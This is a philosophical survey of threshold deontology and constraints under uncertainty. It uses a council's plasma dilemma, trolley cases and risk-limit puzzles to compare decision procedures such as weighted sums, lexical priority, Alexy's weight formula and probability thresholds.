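A lesser-evil justification for harming someone does not imply that he has lost his rights, whereas liability to the harm does. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, gives the example of a man who rushes to save an infant at the edge of a cliff and knocks down a bystander, bruising his ribs. The rescuer acts permissibly but owes the bystander an apology or compensation, whereas someone who kills a villain to save his victim owes the villain nothing. Rodin suggests that this may help explain why people are so reluctant to accept lesser-evil justifications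 for intentional killing, since a dead victim cannot be compensated.

### Thresholds in cost-benefit analysis

The legal scholars Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), apply this structure to economics. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a rule is acceptable if its benefits exceed its costs, even if it infringes a constraint. Zamir and Medina propose keeping this method but using a mathematical *threshold function* to decide whether such a rule is permissible. The function must specify which benefits and costs count, and the shape and size of the threshold.

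A constraint might be overridden only when benefits exceed costs by a fixed amount, or only when they exceed costs by some multiple. A fixed amount gives little protection against large projects, while a multiple gives little against low-cost ones. Suppose a law restricting speech would have benefits of $12m and costs of $10m. It passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it would fail a test requiring benefits to exceed costs by $5m, and also a test requiring benefits to be twice the costs. A law on ten times the scale, with benefits of $120m and costs of $100m, would pass the first of these tests and still fail the second.

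In a response to their critics, Zamir and Medina say they applied constrained cost-benefit analysis to contract law, free speech, counter-terrorism and legal paternalism. The method's chief merit is that it makes officials state what they would accept as a reason for infringing a right. But nobody can verify the threshold they set for doing so, and it may look as solid as the costs beside it. An official who wants to approve a law can lower the threshold as easily as inflate the benefits.

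### Is every threshold arbitrary?

Larry Alexander is the best-known critic of thresholds. One of his objections is that nobody can say why a threshold should be in one place rather than another. For example, nobody can say why torturing an innocent person should be justified by saving 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000.

Not knowing the exact threshold is not a serious problem. People know that arriving five minutes late is fine and arriving three hours late is rude, even though they can't say exactly when lateness becomes rude. Alexander's deeper objection is that thresholds are foreign to deontology, and that its defenders add them only to escape counterexamples. If people's rights forbid killing one of them to save 49, it is unclear what about those rights would permit killing one to save 50.

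In a thesis on moderate deontology, Cook replies to the first complaint by proposing to locate thresholds through a democratic appeal to people's common-sense intuitions. This might be a fair way for a legislature to pick a number, but it is a weaker way to discover what is right, because it implies that a killing could become permissible when opinion shifts. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) addresses the deeper complaint by relating thresholds to a more basic question about conflicts of duty. One answer to that question is that the more stringent duty prevails. On this view, the duty to rescue people becomes more stringent as their number grows, and the threshold is the point at which it becomes more stringent than the duty not to kill. The threshold is then no longer an extra part of the theory, but one still has to explain why the duty to rescue grows with numbers and why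 the duty not to kill does not give way sooner.

Alexander also objects to what happens just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold T is 50 lives, 49 people are trapped in a mine, and the only way to save them is to kill a bystander. The rescuers must let the 49 die. But if they first lure another person into the mine, 50 lives are at stake, and it seems they may now kill the bystander and save everyone else.

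The formula handles this case better than it first appears to if one applies it to the whole plan. If the rescuers did nothing, the extra person would be safe at home, so luring her in and then killing the bystander saves only 49 people who would otherwise have died, which is too few to justify the plan. The case is harder once she is in the mine, because killing the bystander would then save 50. One could refuse to count a life that the rescuers endangered in order to get permission to kill, but it seems harsh to let her and the other 49 die because of what the rescuers did.

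This also does not help if she wanders in by accident. One more life then does make the difference between a forbidden killing and a permitted one. A defender can reply that the last person to arrive does not justify the killing by herself, since each of the 50 contributes equally and any of them could have arrived last. The defender can add that wrongs come in degrees. If T is 50, killing the bystander to save 49 people would be only slightly wrong, while killing him to save two would be gravely wrong. The change at the threshold is therefore smaller than the words "forbidden" and "permitted" suggest.

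This reply makes a constraint look like one heavy weight among others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sliding threshold may always give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that assigns extra weight to what the agent herself does. The council's weighted sum of caused and allowed deaths was a simple example. But the reasons may differ even if the verdicts match. A threshold deontologist thinks the man has a claim against his killers, and that this claim remains even when other claims outweigh it.

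Alexander doubts that it remains. In his view, once the threshold is reached, moderate deontologists treat the people they may sacrifice as expendable resources. Johnson answers with Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between *infringing* a right (acting contrary to it) and *violating* it (infringing it impermissibly). She compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a wealthy entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to a charity, while Janik kills one bystander to save 10,001 people from a bomb. It would be admirable for Claudia to act gladly and without hesitation, but something would be wrong with Janik if he did. Johnson thinks that because Janik has compromised another person's dignity, he should feel "tragic-remorse", which combines guilt and anguish with the knowledge that he had to act.

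Her example makes it plausible that the constraint still applies after something outweighs it. It is less helpful in answering a bystander who asks why his dignity should give way to 10,001 people but not to 9,000. People may also feel anguish for reasons unrelated to constraints, so a consequentialist could expect Janik to feel it too.

### Which baseline?

Suppose the council adopts a threshold of 50 lives for killing the immune man. G leaves out his death, so plasma scores 90 instead of the 89 it scores in the plain sum. Vaccination keeps its score of 87, which already accounts for the 5 people it would kill.

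| Baseline | Lives gained by choosing plasma | Is the gain at least 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 90 − 0 = 90 | Yes |
| Isolation | 90 − 76 = 14 | No |
| Vaccination | 90 − 87 = 3 | No |

Whether the threshold permits the killing depends on what the council compares the killing with. One argument for comparing it with doing nothing appeals to proportionality. McMahan holds that proportionality concerns an act's own good and bad effects, not the good the agent could do by acting differently. By this measure, plasma prevents 90 deaths and causes one.

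But passing this test is not enough to make a killing permissible. If the town had a harmless pill that would save the same 90 people, killing the man would still pass the test when compared with doing nothing, yet nobody would think it permissible. McMahan rules out such killings with a separate requirement of *necessity*, which compares an act with other means to the same end. He imagines soldiers who must stop an enemy from launching a weapon that will kill 1,000 of them. They can stop him with an injury that soon heals or with one that leaves him in pain for life. The lasting injury would be proportionate, because 1,000 lives are at stake, but it would be unnecessary, because the lesser injury would also stop him.

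Necessity is easy to apply when an alternative works equally well. The council's alternatives save fewer people than plasma, but the council can still save 87 people without killing the man. His death is necessary only to save the other 3, so saving those 3 has to justify it. A lesser-evil justification leads to the same conclusion, because it permits harming someone only to prevent harm that the agent could not prevent otherwise. The council should therefore compare plasma with the best alternative, rather than with doing nothing, when it applies the threshold, and by that comparison plasma does not meet it.

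The baseline should be the best alternative that does not break the constraint. If the town had two immune men, either of whose plasma would save 90 people, and nothing else would help, killing one would gain nothing compared with killing the other. If each killing could serve as the baseline for the other, the threshold could never permit either, however many lives were at stake. For someone who thinks that vaccination also breaks the constraint, because it kills 5 people, the baseline becomes isolation, and plasma still falls short of the threshold with a gain of 14.

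The alternative should also serve the same end. If the council could save 200 people abroad with the money it spends on the outbreak, that might be a reason to spend the money abroad, but McMahan would not say that it made fighting the outbreak unnecessary. Vaccination may not fully meet this condition, because 12 of the people it saves have a different disease. Without them, vaccination's score falls to 75 and plasma's gain over it rises to 15, still well below 50.

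The right comparison also depends on which options are open to the agent. A doctor who cannot order a vaccination campaign, and who knows that the council will do nothing, can truthfully say that 90 people will die unless she kills the man. The council cannot say this merely because it would rather not vaccinate. McMahan has come to doubt that any general formula gives the right comparison in every case, because some harms have several potential causes and it may be unclear what would have happened otherwise. This problem does not arise for the council, which knows what each option would lead to.

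Using the best permissible alternative as the baseline protects the man only while that alternative is nearly as good as killing him. If the outbreak were twenty times as large and his plasma were still enough for everyone, every figure in the table would be twenty times as high. Plasma would then save 60 more people than vaccination, and a council with a threshold of 50 lives would be permitted to kill him. Someone who accepts thresholds should accept this too, because those 60 people would lose just as much if he were spared, whether or not vaccination could save 1,740 others.

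## Combining goals, side effects and constraints in one procedure

Suppose the council has decided which benefits count, how much worse it is to kill than to let die, and which acts are forbidden. It still needs a way of putting these answers together. The most familiar is the *weighted sum*, which extends the additive value model to every consideration:

1. Add up each option's weighted scores on everything that matters, including the deaths it causes.
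2. Choose the option with the highest total.

If every life has the same weight, the council chooses plasma, with 89.

Under *removal*, the council applies its constraints before it adds anything up:

1. Strike out every option that breaks a constraint.
2. Score the remaining options as in a weighted sum.
3. Choose the one with the highest total.

A constraint against killing a person for the use of his body rules out the plasma option, and vaccination then beats isolation 87 to 76. But the council chooses isolation if it ignores incidental benefits or counts each death it causes as four deaths.

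| Assumptions | Vaccination | Isolation | Plasma | Weighted sum | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lives count equally | 87 | 76 | 89 | Plasma | Vaccination |
| The 12 do not count | 75 | 76 | 89 | Plasma | Isolation |
| Each caused death counts as 4 | 72 | 76 | 86 | Plasma | Isolation |

The council could still allow an option that violates the constraint if the good it does reaches an overriding threshold. If saving 90 lives falls short of that threshold, the lives have no influence at all. *Strength And Order In Practical Reasoning* calls reasons that work this way, such as the art buyer's promise to his family, *undercutting*. The constraint prevents the 90 lives from justifying the killing, rather than outweighing them.

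The council can't strike out an option for breaking a constraint until it knows what the option would cause. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divide this work into four models for a computer program. An action model works out what happens, a causal model traces which events led to which, a model of the good evaluates the events, and a model of the right determines which actions are permissible. They criticise an earlier program because the programmer told the computer which actions were intentional killings, so the program did none of the moral reasoning itself. Keeping the models separate also lets a user change one without changing the others. For example, the council could stop counting the 12 without reconsidering whether it may use the immune man.

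### When every option breaks a constraint

*Lexical priority* can also put constraints first, but it ranks the options instead of striking any out:

1. Rank the options by the constraints they break, with the fewest and least serious breaches first.
2. Rank options that tie by their weighted sums.
3. Choose the option at the top.

Vaccination, isolation and doing nothing tie on the constraint because none of them breaks it. The council therefore makes the same choice as under removal, and plasma comes last, below doing nothing.

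The two procedures give different results when every option violates a constraint. Suppose vaccination and isolation are impossible, and the council has promised to treat the sick, which it can do only with the man's plasma. If breaking a promise also violates a constraint, removal eliminates both taking the plasma and doing nothing, so the council has no guidance. Under lexical priority, the council should break the promise, as long as killing counts as the more serious violation.

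Lexical priority needs two safeguards. First, the council should count only its present breaches of constraints. If it also counted future ones, it would have to kill one person now to stop itself from killing two later, which many defenders of constraints reject. Second, it should not give every constraint priority over lives, or it would have to let 90 people die rather than break a promise to meet on Tuesday. Removal has this second problem too, and the natural solution in both procedures is to give minor constraints low thresholds.

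### Critical questions

These procedures start from a full list of options and their effects, but a real council usually starts with one member's proposal. The computer scientists Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon developed a method that suits this situation. In *Justifying Practical Reasoning*, they and McBurney treat an argument for doing something as *presumptive*, meaning that people may accept it until someone raises a good enough objection. They look for objections with a list of *critical questions*, extended from one by the philosopher Douglas Walton.

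A proposal must first take a standard form: in the present circumstances, the agent should perform a certain act, which will lead to new circumstances, achieve a goal and promote the value that makes the goal worth achieving. A member who favours plasma, for example, would argue that in an outbreak that will kill 100 people, the council should drain the immune man, because 90 of the 100 will then survive, which achieves the goal of preventing outbreak deaths and promotes the value of saving lives.

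| Critical question | Plasma | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reach its goal? | It prevents 90 of 100 deaths | It prevents 80 of 100 deaths |
| Does it have bad side effects? | Using the man's body kills him | It kills 5 residents |
| Does it promote other values? | It saves money | It saves 12 people from another disease |
| Does it block a better act? | Vaccination would spare the man | Plasma would save 2 more lives on balance, and isolation would kill nobody |

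Nearly every proposal gets some bad answers, so the council needs to decide which objections are fatal. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon attach a value to every argument, including the objections. Each *audience*, such as a council member, ranks the values. An objection succeeds unless the audience ranks the value of the argument it attacks above the objection's own value, or the objection relies on a defeated argument.

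Suppose the values are saving lives, not using people and not causing deaths as side effects. A member who ranks them in the order *not using people, saving lives, not causing deaths* will reason as follows:

1. The objection that plasma uses the man succeeds, because not using people ranks above saving lives.
2. The objection that vaccination blocks plasma fails, because plasma is already out.
3. The objection that vaccination kills 5 people fails, because saving lives ranks above not causing deaths.
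4. The case for isolation is that it kills nobody. The objection that it saves 16 fewer people than vaccination succeeds, again because saving lives ranks higher.

She therefore chooses vaccination. If she instead ranked not causing deaths above saving lives, the objection to vaccination would succeed and she would choose isolation. A member who ranked saving lives first would choose plasma.

The method is a good way to find out what people disagree about. If two members disagree about whether the vaccine works, evidence might settle the matter, but it will not if they order their values differently. The method's weakness is that members order their values without regard to amounts. The member who chose vaccination would have to accept a vaccine that killed 79 people to save 80, unless she added another value or some way of comparing numbers.

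### Alexy's weight formula

Constitutional courts often have to decide whether a law that serves one principle interferes too much with another. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a formula for this in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003):

relative weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how seriously the law interferes with the first principle, and I₂ is how seriously not having the law would interfere with the second. W is the importance of each principle in the abstract, and R is the reliability of the evidence on each side. The first principle prevails if the result is above 1, and the second if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which Alexy leaves to the legislature's discretion.

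Alexy gives light, moderate and serious interference the values 1, 2 and 4. He gives reliable evidence a value of 1, plausible evidence ½, and evidence that is merely not evidently false ¼. The interference values double at each step because he thinks a principle resists more and more strongly as interference with it grows.

The formula brings out a cost of isolation that a count of lives leaves out, which is that the sick lose their liberty. Suppose that the council considers this a moderate interference (2) and that it is certain to happen (1). Letting people die would be a serious interference with their right to life (4), but suppose that the evidence that isolation will prevent these deaths is only plausible (½). If liberty has an abstract weight of 2 and life has one of 4, the relative weight of liberty is

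(2 × 2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4 × ½) = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5

The right to life prevails, and the council may isolate the sick.

Critics object that these numbers are more precise than anyone's judgment can be. The next table shows how much the result depends on whether the council rates the confinement as moderate or serious, and on whether it scores the three grades of interference and importance as 1, 2 and 4 or as 1, 2 and 3.

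| Interference with liberty | Scale of 1, 2, 4 | Scale of 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 (life prevails) | 4 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.89 (life prevails) |
| Serious | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 (stalemate) | 6 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 1.33 (liberty prevails) |

If the confinement is serious, the choice of scale decides whether the council may isolate anyone, and the facts of the outbreak do not show which scale is correct. Alexy replies that the formula does for balancing what a logical scheme does for applying a rule. It shows the premises behind a verdict, and judges still have to argue for each one. This is a fair defence of the formula as a checklist, but it does not justify relying on the arithmetic when a case is close.

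The formula also handles the immune man badly. Killing him seriously interferes with the right to life, and so does letting 90 people die, so with reliable evidence the result is (4 × 4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4 × 1) = 1. The number of people makes no difference because the scale has no grade above serious, and the stalemate would leave the council free to kill him. In a similar case in 2006, the reasoning of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was closer to removal than to this kind of balancing. The court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects to save others.

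### Consistency when the options change

A procedure could give a plausible verdict on every case and still be incoherent. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies but switches to brownies on learning that crème caramel is also available, even though nothing about the pie or the brownies has changed.

The diner breaks a rule called *contraction consistency*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, if one may choose A from some set of options, one may also choose A from any smaller set that includes A. The diner may choose brownies from three desserts but not from two. Under *expansion consistency*, if A and B are both permissible choices from some set, then from any larger set either both are permissible or neither is.

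A weighted sum satisfies both conditions as long as an option's score does not depend on what else is available. The option with the highest total still has the highest total when other options are removed. Removal and lexical priority also satisfy contraction consistency, as long as the alternatives do not affect whether an option breaks a constraint.

A threshold can conflict with expansion consistency. Suppose the council's only options are plasma and doing nothing, and that it may kill the man, but need not, if this gains at least 50 lives. Both options are then permissible. If the council could also hand out masks that would save 10 people with almost no downside, plasma would still pass the threshold, with a gain of 80 lives, but doing nothing would now be wrong. This does not seem irrational. Expansion consistency is plausible if all permissible options must be equally good, but some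 permissible options may be far better than others.

### Harming someone less

Frances Kamm discovered a harder problem for contraction consistency, which she calls *secondary permissibility*. Pummer (2022), in *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*, presents it with a trolley that is about to kill five people. A bystander might be able to turn the trolley onto a man, killing him as a side effect. She might also be able to stop the trolley by hurling the man at it, leaving him permanently paralysed from the waist down. Most people find the following verdicts plausible, provided that the bystander may always do nothing.

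| Available options | Turn the trolley | Hurl the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn or do nothing | Permissible | Not available | Permissible |
| Hurl or do nothing | Not available | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Turn, hurl or do nothing | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |

Hurling the man is wrong when it is the only way to save the five, because it uses him. But if the bystander could otherwise permissibly kill him by turning, it seems better for everyone, including him, that she paralyse him by hurling him instead. These verdicts break contraction consistency, because hurling is permissible with three options but impermissible when turning is removed. They also break expansion consistency, because turning and doing nothing are both permissible in the first row, but only doing nothing, of those two, is permissible in the last.

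No procedure that gives each option a fixed score can produce all of these verdicts. Removal does especially badly. It would rule out hurling because hurling uses the man, and the bystander could then save the five only by killing the man.

Kamm argues that the bystander may hurl the man because this substitutes for something worse that she could permissibly do to him. Pummer points out that once she may hurl him, turning the trolley no longer seems permissible. Peter Graham's interpretation of Kamm avoids this difficulty by separating proportionality from necessity. Turning is proportionate, because saving five people is enough to justify killing one as a side effect. Hurling is disproportionate by itself, because using someone requires a stronger justification. But being disproportionate does not rule out hurling if a proportionate alternative would achieve the same good and harm the man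 more. Turning is then unnecessary, because hurling achieves the same good with less harm.

Pummer thinks the man's consent also matters. The man might say, "Don't harm me, but if you are going to, hurl me." Pummer calls this *contrastive consent*, which resembles telling a visitor not to come in, but to take off her shoes if she does. The man waives his complaint against being hurled *rather than* killed, though he has not agreed to be hurled. If he refuses to give even contrastive consent, Pummer thinks the bystander may turn the trolley but may not hurl him.

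Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, replies that people hardly ever say such things, and that the bystander does not need to hear them. If the man has no preference between death and paralysis, surely she may choose the lesser harm. At most, she needs him not to prefer being killed. But if hurling him would only break his arm, she could not kill him instead, even if he preferred to die.

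Graham also denies that harming someone as a means is always a worse wrong than harming someone as a side effect. Suppose an agent can save a stranger's toe only by killing one person as a side effect or by paralysing another as a means. Both acts would be wrong, but a conscientious person who had to choose between them would prefer to paralyse. Graham thinks the good an act does can justify some ways of causing harm and not others, but that this does not make the unjustifiable ways worse in every comparison. If he is right, the council cannot represent a constraint against using people by giving more weight to harm caused that way.

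Pummer's account needs an addition when there is a second victim. Suppose turning the trolley would save ten people but kill both A and B, while hurling A would save the ten and only paralyse him. It seems the bystander may hurl A even if A refuses contrastive consent. Pummer explains that if the choice were A's, he would have a duty to choose being hurled, because it would harm him no more than being killed and would save B.

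Some philosophers would reject the verdict instead. *Against Substitutive Harm* (2016) argues that harming the man as a substitute is morally no different from ordinary cases of using people. Double effect has a related problem, since it may permit killing several people as a side effect while forbidding killing fewer of them as a means. *Why Kamm's Principle of Secondary Permissibility Cannot Save the Doctrine* (2015) argues that defenders of double effect cannot solve this problem by appealing to Kamm's principle.

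Rejecting the verdict has serious drawbacks. If hurling is wrong even when the bystander could turn the trolley, she must either let five people die or kill a man who would rather be paralysed. If hurling is permissible even when it is the only way to save the five, the constraint against using people no longer protects him. Contraction consistency, at least in this form, seems easier to give up, because it assumes that the reasons for and against an option stay the same when the alternatives change. That is reasonable when choosing desserts, but a man's complaint about being paralysed can depend on what the agent might otherwise have done to him.

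One could also keep the condition and describe the options more fully. In Amartya Sen's example, a modest guest will take a certain slice of cake only if it is not the largest. The guest looks inconsistent until one distinguishes taking that slice from taking the largest slice. Likewise, "hurling him instead of killing him" could count as a different option from simply hurling him. But if the diner could also describe his dessert as "brownies when there is crème caramel", no choice would ever be inconsistent. A new description should therefore count only if it identifies a difference that gives someone a reason, as being spared a worse harm does.

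Removal can accommodate the verdict with extra steps:

1. Strike out every option that breaks a constraint.
2. Restore an option if it achieves the same good as a surviving one and harms the same victim less.
3. Strike out any surviving option that has become unnecessary.
4. Choose the best of what remains.

Pummer suggests a further limit. If the bystander would never turn the trolley, and would leave the man unharmed if she did not hurl him, the fact that she could kill him may not entitle her to paralyse him. The extra steps do not change the council's decision, because none of its other options would harm the immune man.

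### Consequentializing

Lexical priority already treats a constraint as a way of ranking options. Some philosophers conclude that a theory with constraints is a form of consequentialism. To *consequentialize* such a theory is to rank outcomes so that an act is right on the original theory if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a theory on which acts are right if they accord with God's will, and God wills that people obey the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist version ranks any outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment below any in which she does not.

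Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe for taking whatever features of an act are relevant under a theory and building them into the act's consequences. For an absolute constraint, Dreier gives breaches a negative weight with lexical priority over everything else. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes another version, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. The lexical version is better at ranking bad options, because assigning infinite disvalue to killings would make two no worse than one.

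A ranking that is the same for everyone cannot easily capture a constraint. Suppose that neither the council nor the neighbouring town may kill one person to stop the other from killing two. If the right act always has the better outcome, then

1. the council's killing one is worse than the town's killing two,
2. the town's killing two is worse than the town's killing one,
3. the town's killing one is worse than the council's killing two, and
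4. the council's killing two is worse than the council's killing one.

Together these imply that the council's killing one is worse than itself. The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking, so that the council ranks its own killings lowest and the town ranks its own lowest. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* claims that separate rankings are unnecessary, because an agent-neutral theory can include constraints if it assesses outcomes in first-personal terms.

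Brown requires a consequentialist theory to be neutral between agents, so he thinks some theories cannot be consequentialized. He also argues that consequentialism rules out moral dilemmas. If the council can rank all of a finite number of options, at least one must be at the top, and choosing it is right. A theory on which both killing the man and breaking the promise are wrong therefore has no consequentialist equivalent. Removal can express such a theory by striking out every option, but lexical priority cannot. Secondary permissibility is also difficult to capture, because a fixed ranking satisfies contraction consistency. A consequentializer would have to include in the outcome what else the agent could have done, which amounts to redescribing the options.

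Supporters of consequentializing want to keep the utilitarian idea they find compelling, that it cannot be wrong to bring about the best outcome, without accepting that the council may drain the man. Critics reply that the new theory matches the old verdicts but loses the explanation for them. Someone who believes in the constraint thinks killing the man is wrong because he has a claim against being killed. A consequentializer says it is wrong because the outcome ranks below the alternatives, but the only reason to rank it there seems to be that killing him is wrong.

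Brown illustrates the worry with a man who asks a painter to paint his red house blue. If the painter instead builds a blue replica next door, the man's house is still red. Brown answers the worry on behalf of the consequentializers by treating "the good" as a technical term for whatever agents ought to maximise. A theory with constraints then implies that its matching ranking is a ranking of the good, so the theory was already consequentialist.

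The technical definition preserves the equivalence but loses the argument for wanting it. In the ordinary sense of "better", the claim that one should bring about the better outcome is compelling, but it is hard to believe that five murders in the neighbouring town are better than one killing by the council. In the technical sense, the council can rank the five murders higher, but "do what is best" then means little more than "do what you ought to do". The rewriting may still be useful to someone who rejects it as an explanation, because a council that faces uncertain outcomes needs some way to compare them.

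## Acts that might break a constraint: limits on probability

So far the council has known which of its options would break a constraint, but agents are often unsure. A driver cannot be certain that she will not hit a pedestrian. Agents can also be unsure about things other than consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who cannot remember the details of a promise, and people in danger from someone who may not realise that he is endangering them.

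### Why some risk must be permissible

Suppose an absolute constraint forbids killing innocent people. The simplest way to extend it to uncertain cases is to forbid every act that might kill one, which would rule out driving a friend to the airport. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that an absolute duty to keep promises would be even more restrictive if extended this way, because almost anything a person does might break a promise she has forgotten.

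At the other extreme, the constraint could forbid only acts that are certain to break it. Huemer objects that it would then hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain. It would not forbid firing into a crowd, for example, because the shooter might miss.

The natural solution is to set a *probability limit*, t, between 0 and 1. If the chance that an act breaks the constraint is above t, the act is wrong however much good it would do. If the chance is below t, the act is permissible as long as it does enough good. Unlike an overriding threshold, t is a probability, and it can be lower for more serious constraints. For example, t might be 10 per cent for breaking a promise and 0.1 per cent for killing.

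Huemer argues that absolutists who forbid only intended harm still need a limit on probability. They could forbid all intended killing of the innocent and still let the driver drive, since she does not intend to hit anyone. But some agents intend to harm a person who may or may not be innocent, as a court does when it punishes a defendant. Absolutists cannot excuse the court just because it does not intend the defendant to be innocent. That would also excuse a terror bomber, whose plan would work just as well if everyone in the city turned out to be a soldier. A rule that condemns the bomber must therefore cover intended harm to someone who is *probably* innocent, and its defenders have to decide what probability of innocence is too high.

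### Is every limit arbitrary?

Jackson and Smith (2016), in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*, object that any choice of t is arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, illustrates the objection with someone who has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. It is hard to believe that there is nothing wrong with going if the chance of breaking a promise is 27 per cent, but that it is strictly forbidden at 28 per cent.

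A similar objection applies to overriding thresholds, but crossing a probability limit makes a bigger difference. If the limit t is 5 per cent, saving ten people might justify a 4.9 per cent risk of killing an innocent person, but saving a million could not justify a 5.1 per cent risk. A legislature might set such a limit for convenience, but an absolutist needs some reason to think that the limit is part of morality.

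### The two skiers

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a harder problem. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier above it. The moral theory in the example requires killing a skier who does this deliberately, but absolutely forbids killing one who is unaware of the danger.

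Suppose that t is 5 per cent, and that each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Each shot is then permissible, because 4 per cent is below the limit. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is

1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784, or 7.84 per cent.

This is above the limit, so the rescuer may shoot either skier but not both.

Sometimes two acts that are individually permissible are wrong in combination. In one of Huemer's examples, cutting either of two wires will defuse a bomb, but cutting both will set it off, so cutting one wire changes the effect of cutting the other. Shooting one skier, however, doesn't change the chance that the other is innocent or the number of people the other shot would save. Huemer therefore thinks that if each shot is permissible whether or not the rescuer fires the other, firing both should be permissible.

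The limit still seems arbitrary if it applies only to single acts and each shot counts as a separate act. Suppose the rescuer is such a good marksman that he can kill both skiers with one bullet. This single act has a 7.84 per cent chance of killing someone innocent, so the limit forbids it. Yet it saves the same 20 people as two shots would, and puts the same two skiers at risk. It is hard to see why he should be allowed to save them with two bullets but not with one.

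### Adding up an agent's risks

Another reply applies the limit to a whole series of acts. Huemer attributes roughly this view to Patrick Hawley. The rescuer's first shot uses up most of the permitted risk, so the second becomes wrong because it would bring the total above 5 per cent. This makes the verdicts consistent, but it means the second group of ten dies because he has already saved the first.

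This problem can be even worse in criminal trials. With a 5 per cent limit on the risk of convicting an innocent person, a jury could convict a defendant who was 95 per cent likely to be guilty. But if the same jury had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, it would need to be about 99 per cent sure. Jurors on the same case could need different levels of proof, depending on how often each had served before.

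If the risks that other people take also count, every conviction makes the next one harder to justify. Suppose the courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.005 per cent, a thousandth of the limit. After 100,000 convictions, the chance that they have punished at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.99995¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, or 99.3 per cent.

We have good reason to reject the rule, because it would forbid almost any system of criminal justice in a large country, no matter how careful its courts were.

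### A separate limit for each person

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more promising reply by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch. They argue that constraints protect individuals, so the limit should apply to the risk an agent imposes on each person. Neither skier faces more than a 4 per cent chance of being killed while innocent, and neither can object on his own behalf to the risk the other faces. The rescuer may therefore shoot both, with one bullet or two. Courts may also keep convicting people, as long as each defendant has only a small chance of being innocent.

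This solves the problem of the skiers, but the problem returns when one person faces several risks. Suppose the immune man would probably survive giving plasma, but each session had a 4 per cent chance of killing him. Setting aside the wrong of seizing him, a limit of 5 per cent would permit either of two sessions on its own but not both together, since his chance of dying in one or the other is again 7.84 per cent.

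A defender could add up all the risks that an agent imposes on the same person. This seems right for two sessions in one week, because the man can object to the whole ordeal. But someone who drives past the same neighbour every morning for 40 years also imposes many risks on him, and it would be odd if she eventually had to stop because the total had reached the limit. The defender therefore needs a rule for which risks to add together. Huemer grants that repeated risks to the same person are less common than risks to different people, so the reply is still an improvement.

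His other, more damaging objection is that a limit for each person can favour spreading a risk over many people, even if this makes it much more likely that someone will die. Suppose t is 1 per cent and the agent must choose between two acts that would do the same enormous amount of good.

| Risk of death for each person | People at risk | Average number of deaths | Chance that someone dies | Verdict |
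|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 1 | 0.011 | 1.1% | Forbidden |
| 0.9%, independently | 1,000 | 9 | 99.99% | Permissible |

Huemer gives a more extreme example, with a limit of 10 per cent. A soldier can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can instead have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids the shot because 10.1 per cent is over the limit, but it permits the missile because nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10 per cent risk.

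Defenders of the rule can point out that an act must not only stay below the limit but also do enough good to justify the deaths it causes. This would rule out the missile if ending the war saved few lives, but Huemer stipulates that either act would save many times more people than it killed. The individual limit may correctly describe what each person can object to, but other things must also matter when an agent chooses between imposing different risks.

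### Small risks that still seem wrong

Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, argues that a limit can also permit too much when only one person is at risk. Suppose someone puts a bullet in one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing him is 1 in 600,000. With enough revolvers, it would be lower than the chance that making toast starts a fire that kills a neighbour. A limit that allows people to make toast just because they like it would then also allow them to play this game for fun, which nobody may do.

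Smith argues against the obvious explanation, that the player intends to impose the risk, with the example of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays only because someone has offered him toast for doing so. This man doesn't want to endanger anyone, but he acts hardly any better. Smith proposes that we consider how abnormal a harm would be, as well as how probable it is. Something has to go wrong for a toaster to burn down a house, whereas nothing unusual has to happen for the player to pick the loaded revolver. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* uses the same idea to define which risks are small enough to ignore.

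The proposal explains the difference between the toaster and the revolvers better than any probability limit could. It is less clear how to apply it to large groups, because one still has to decide whether to assess the risk to each person or to the group. A fatal reaction to a vaccine seems abnormal in any one patient, but a few among 100,000 patients may be normal.

### Deriving a limit from stochastic dominance

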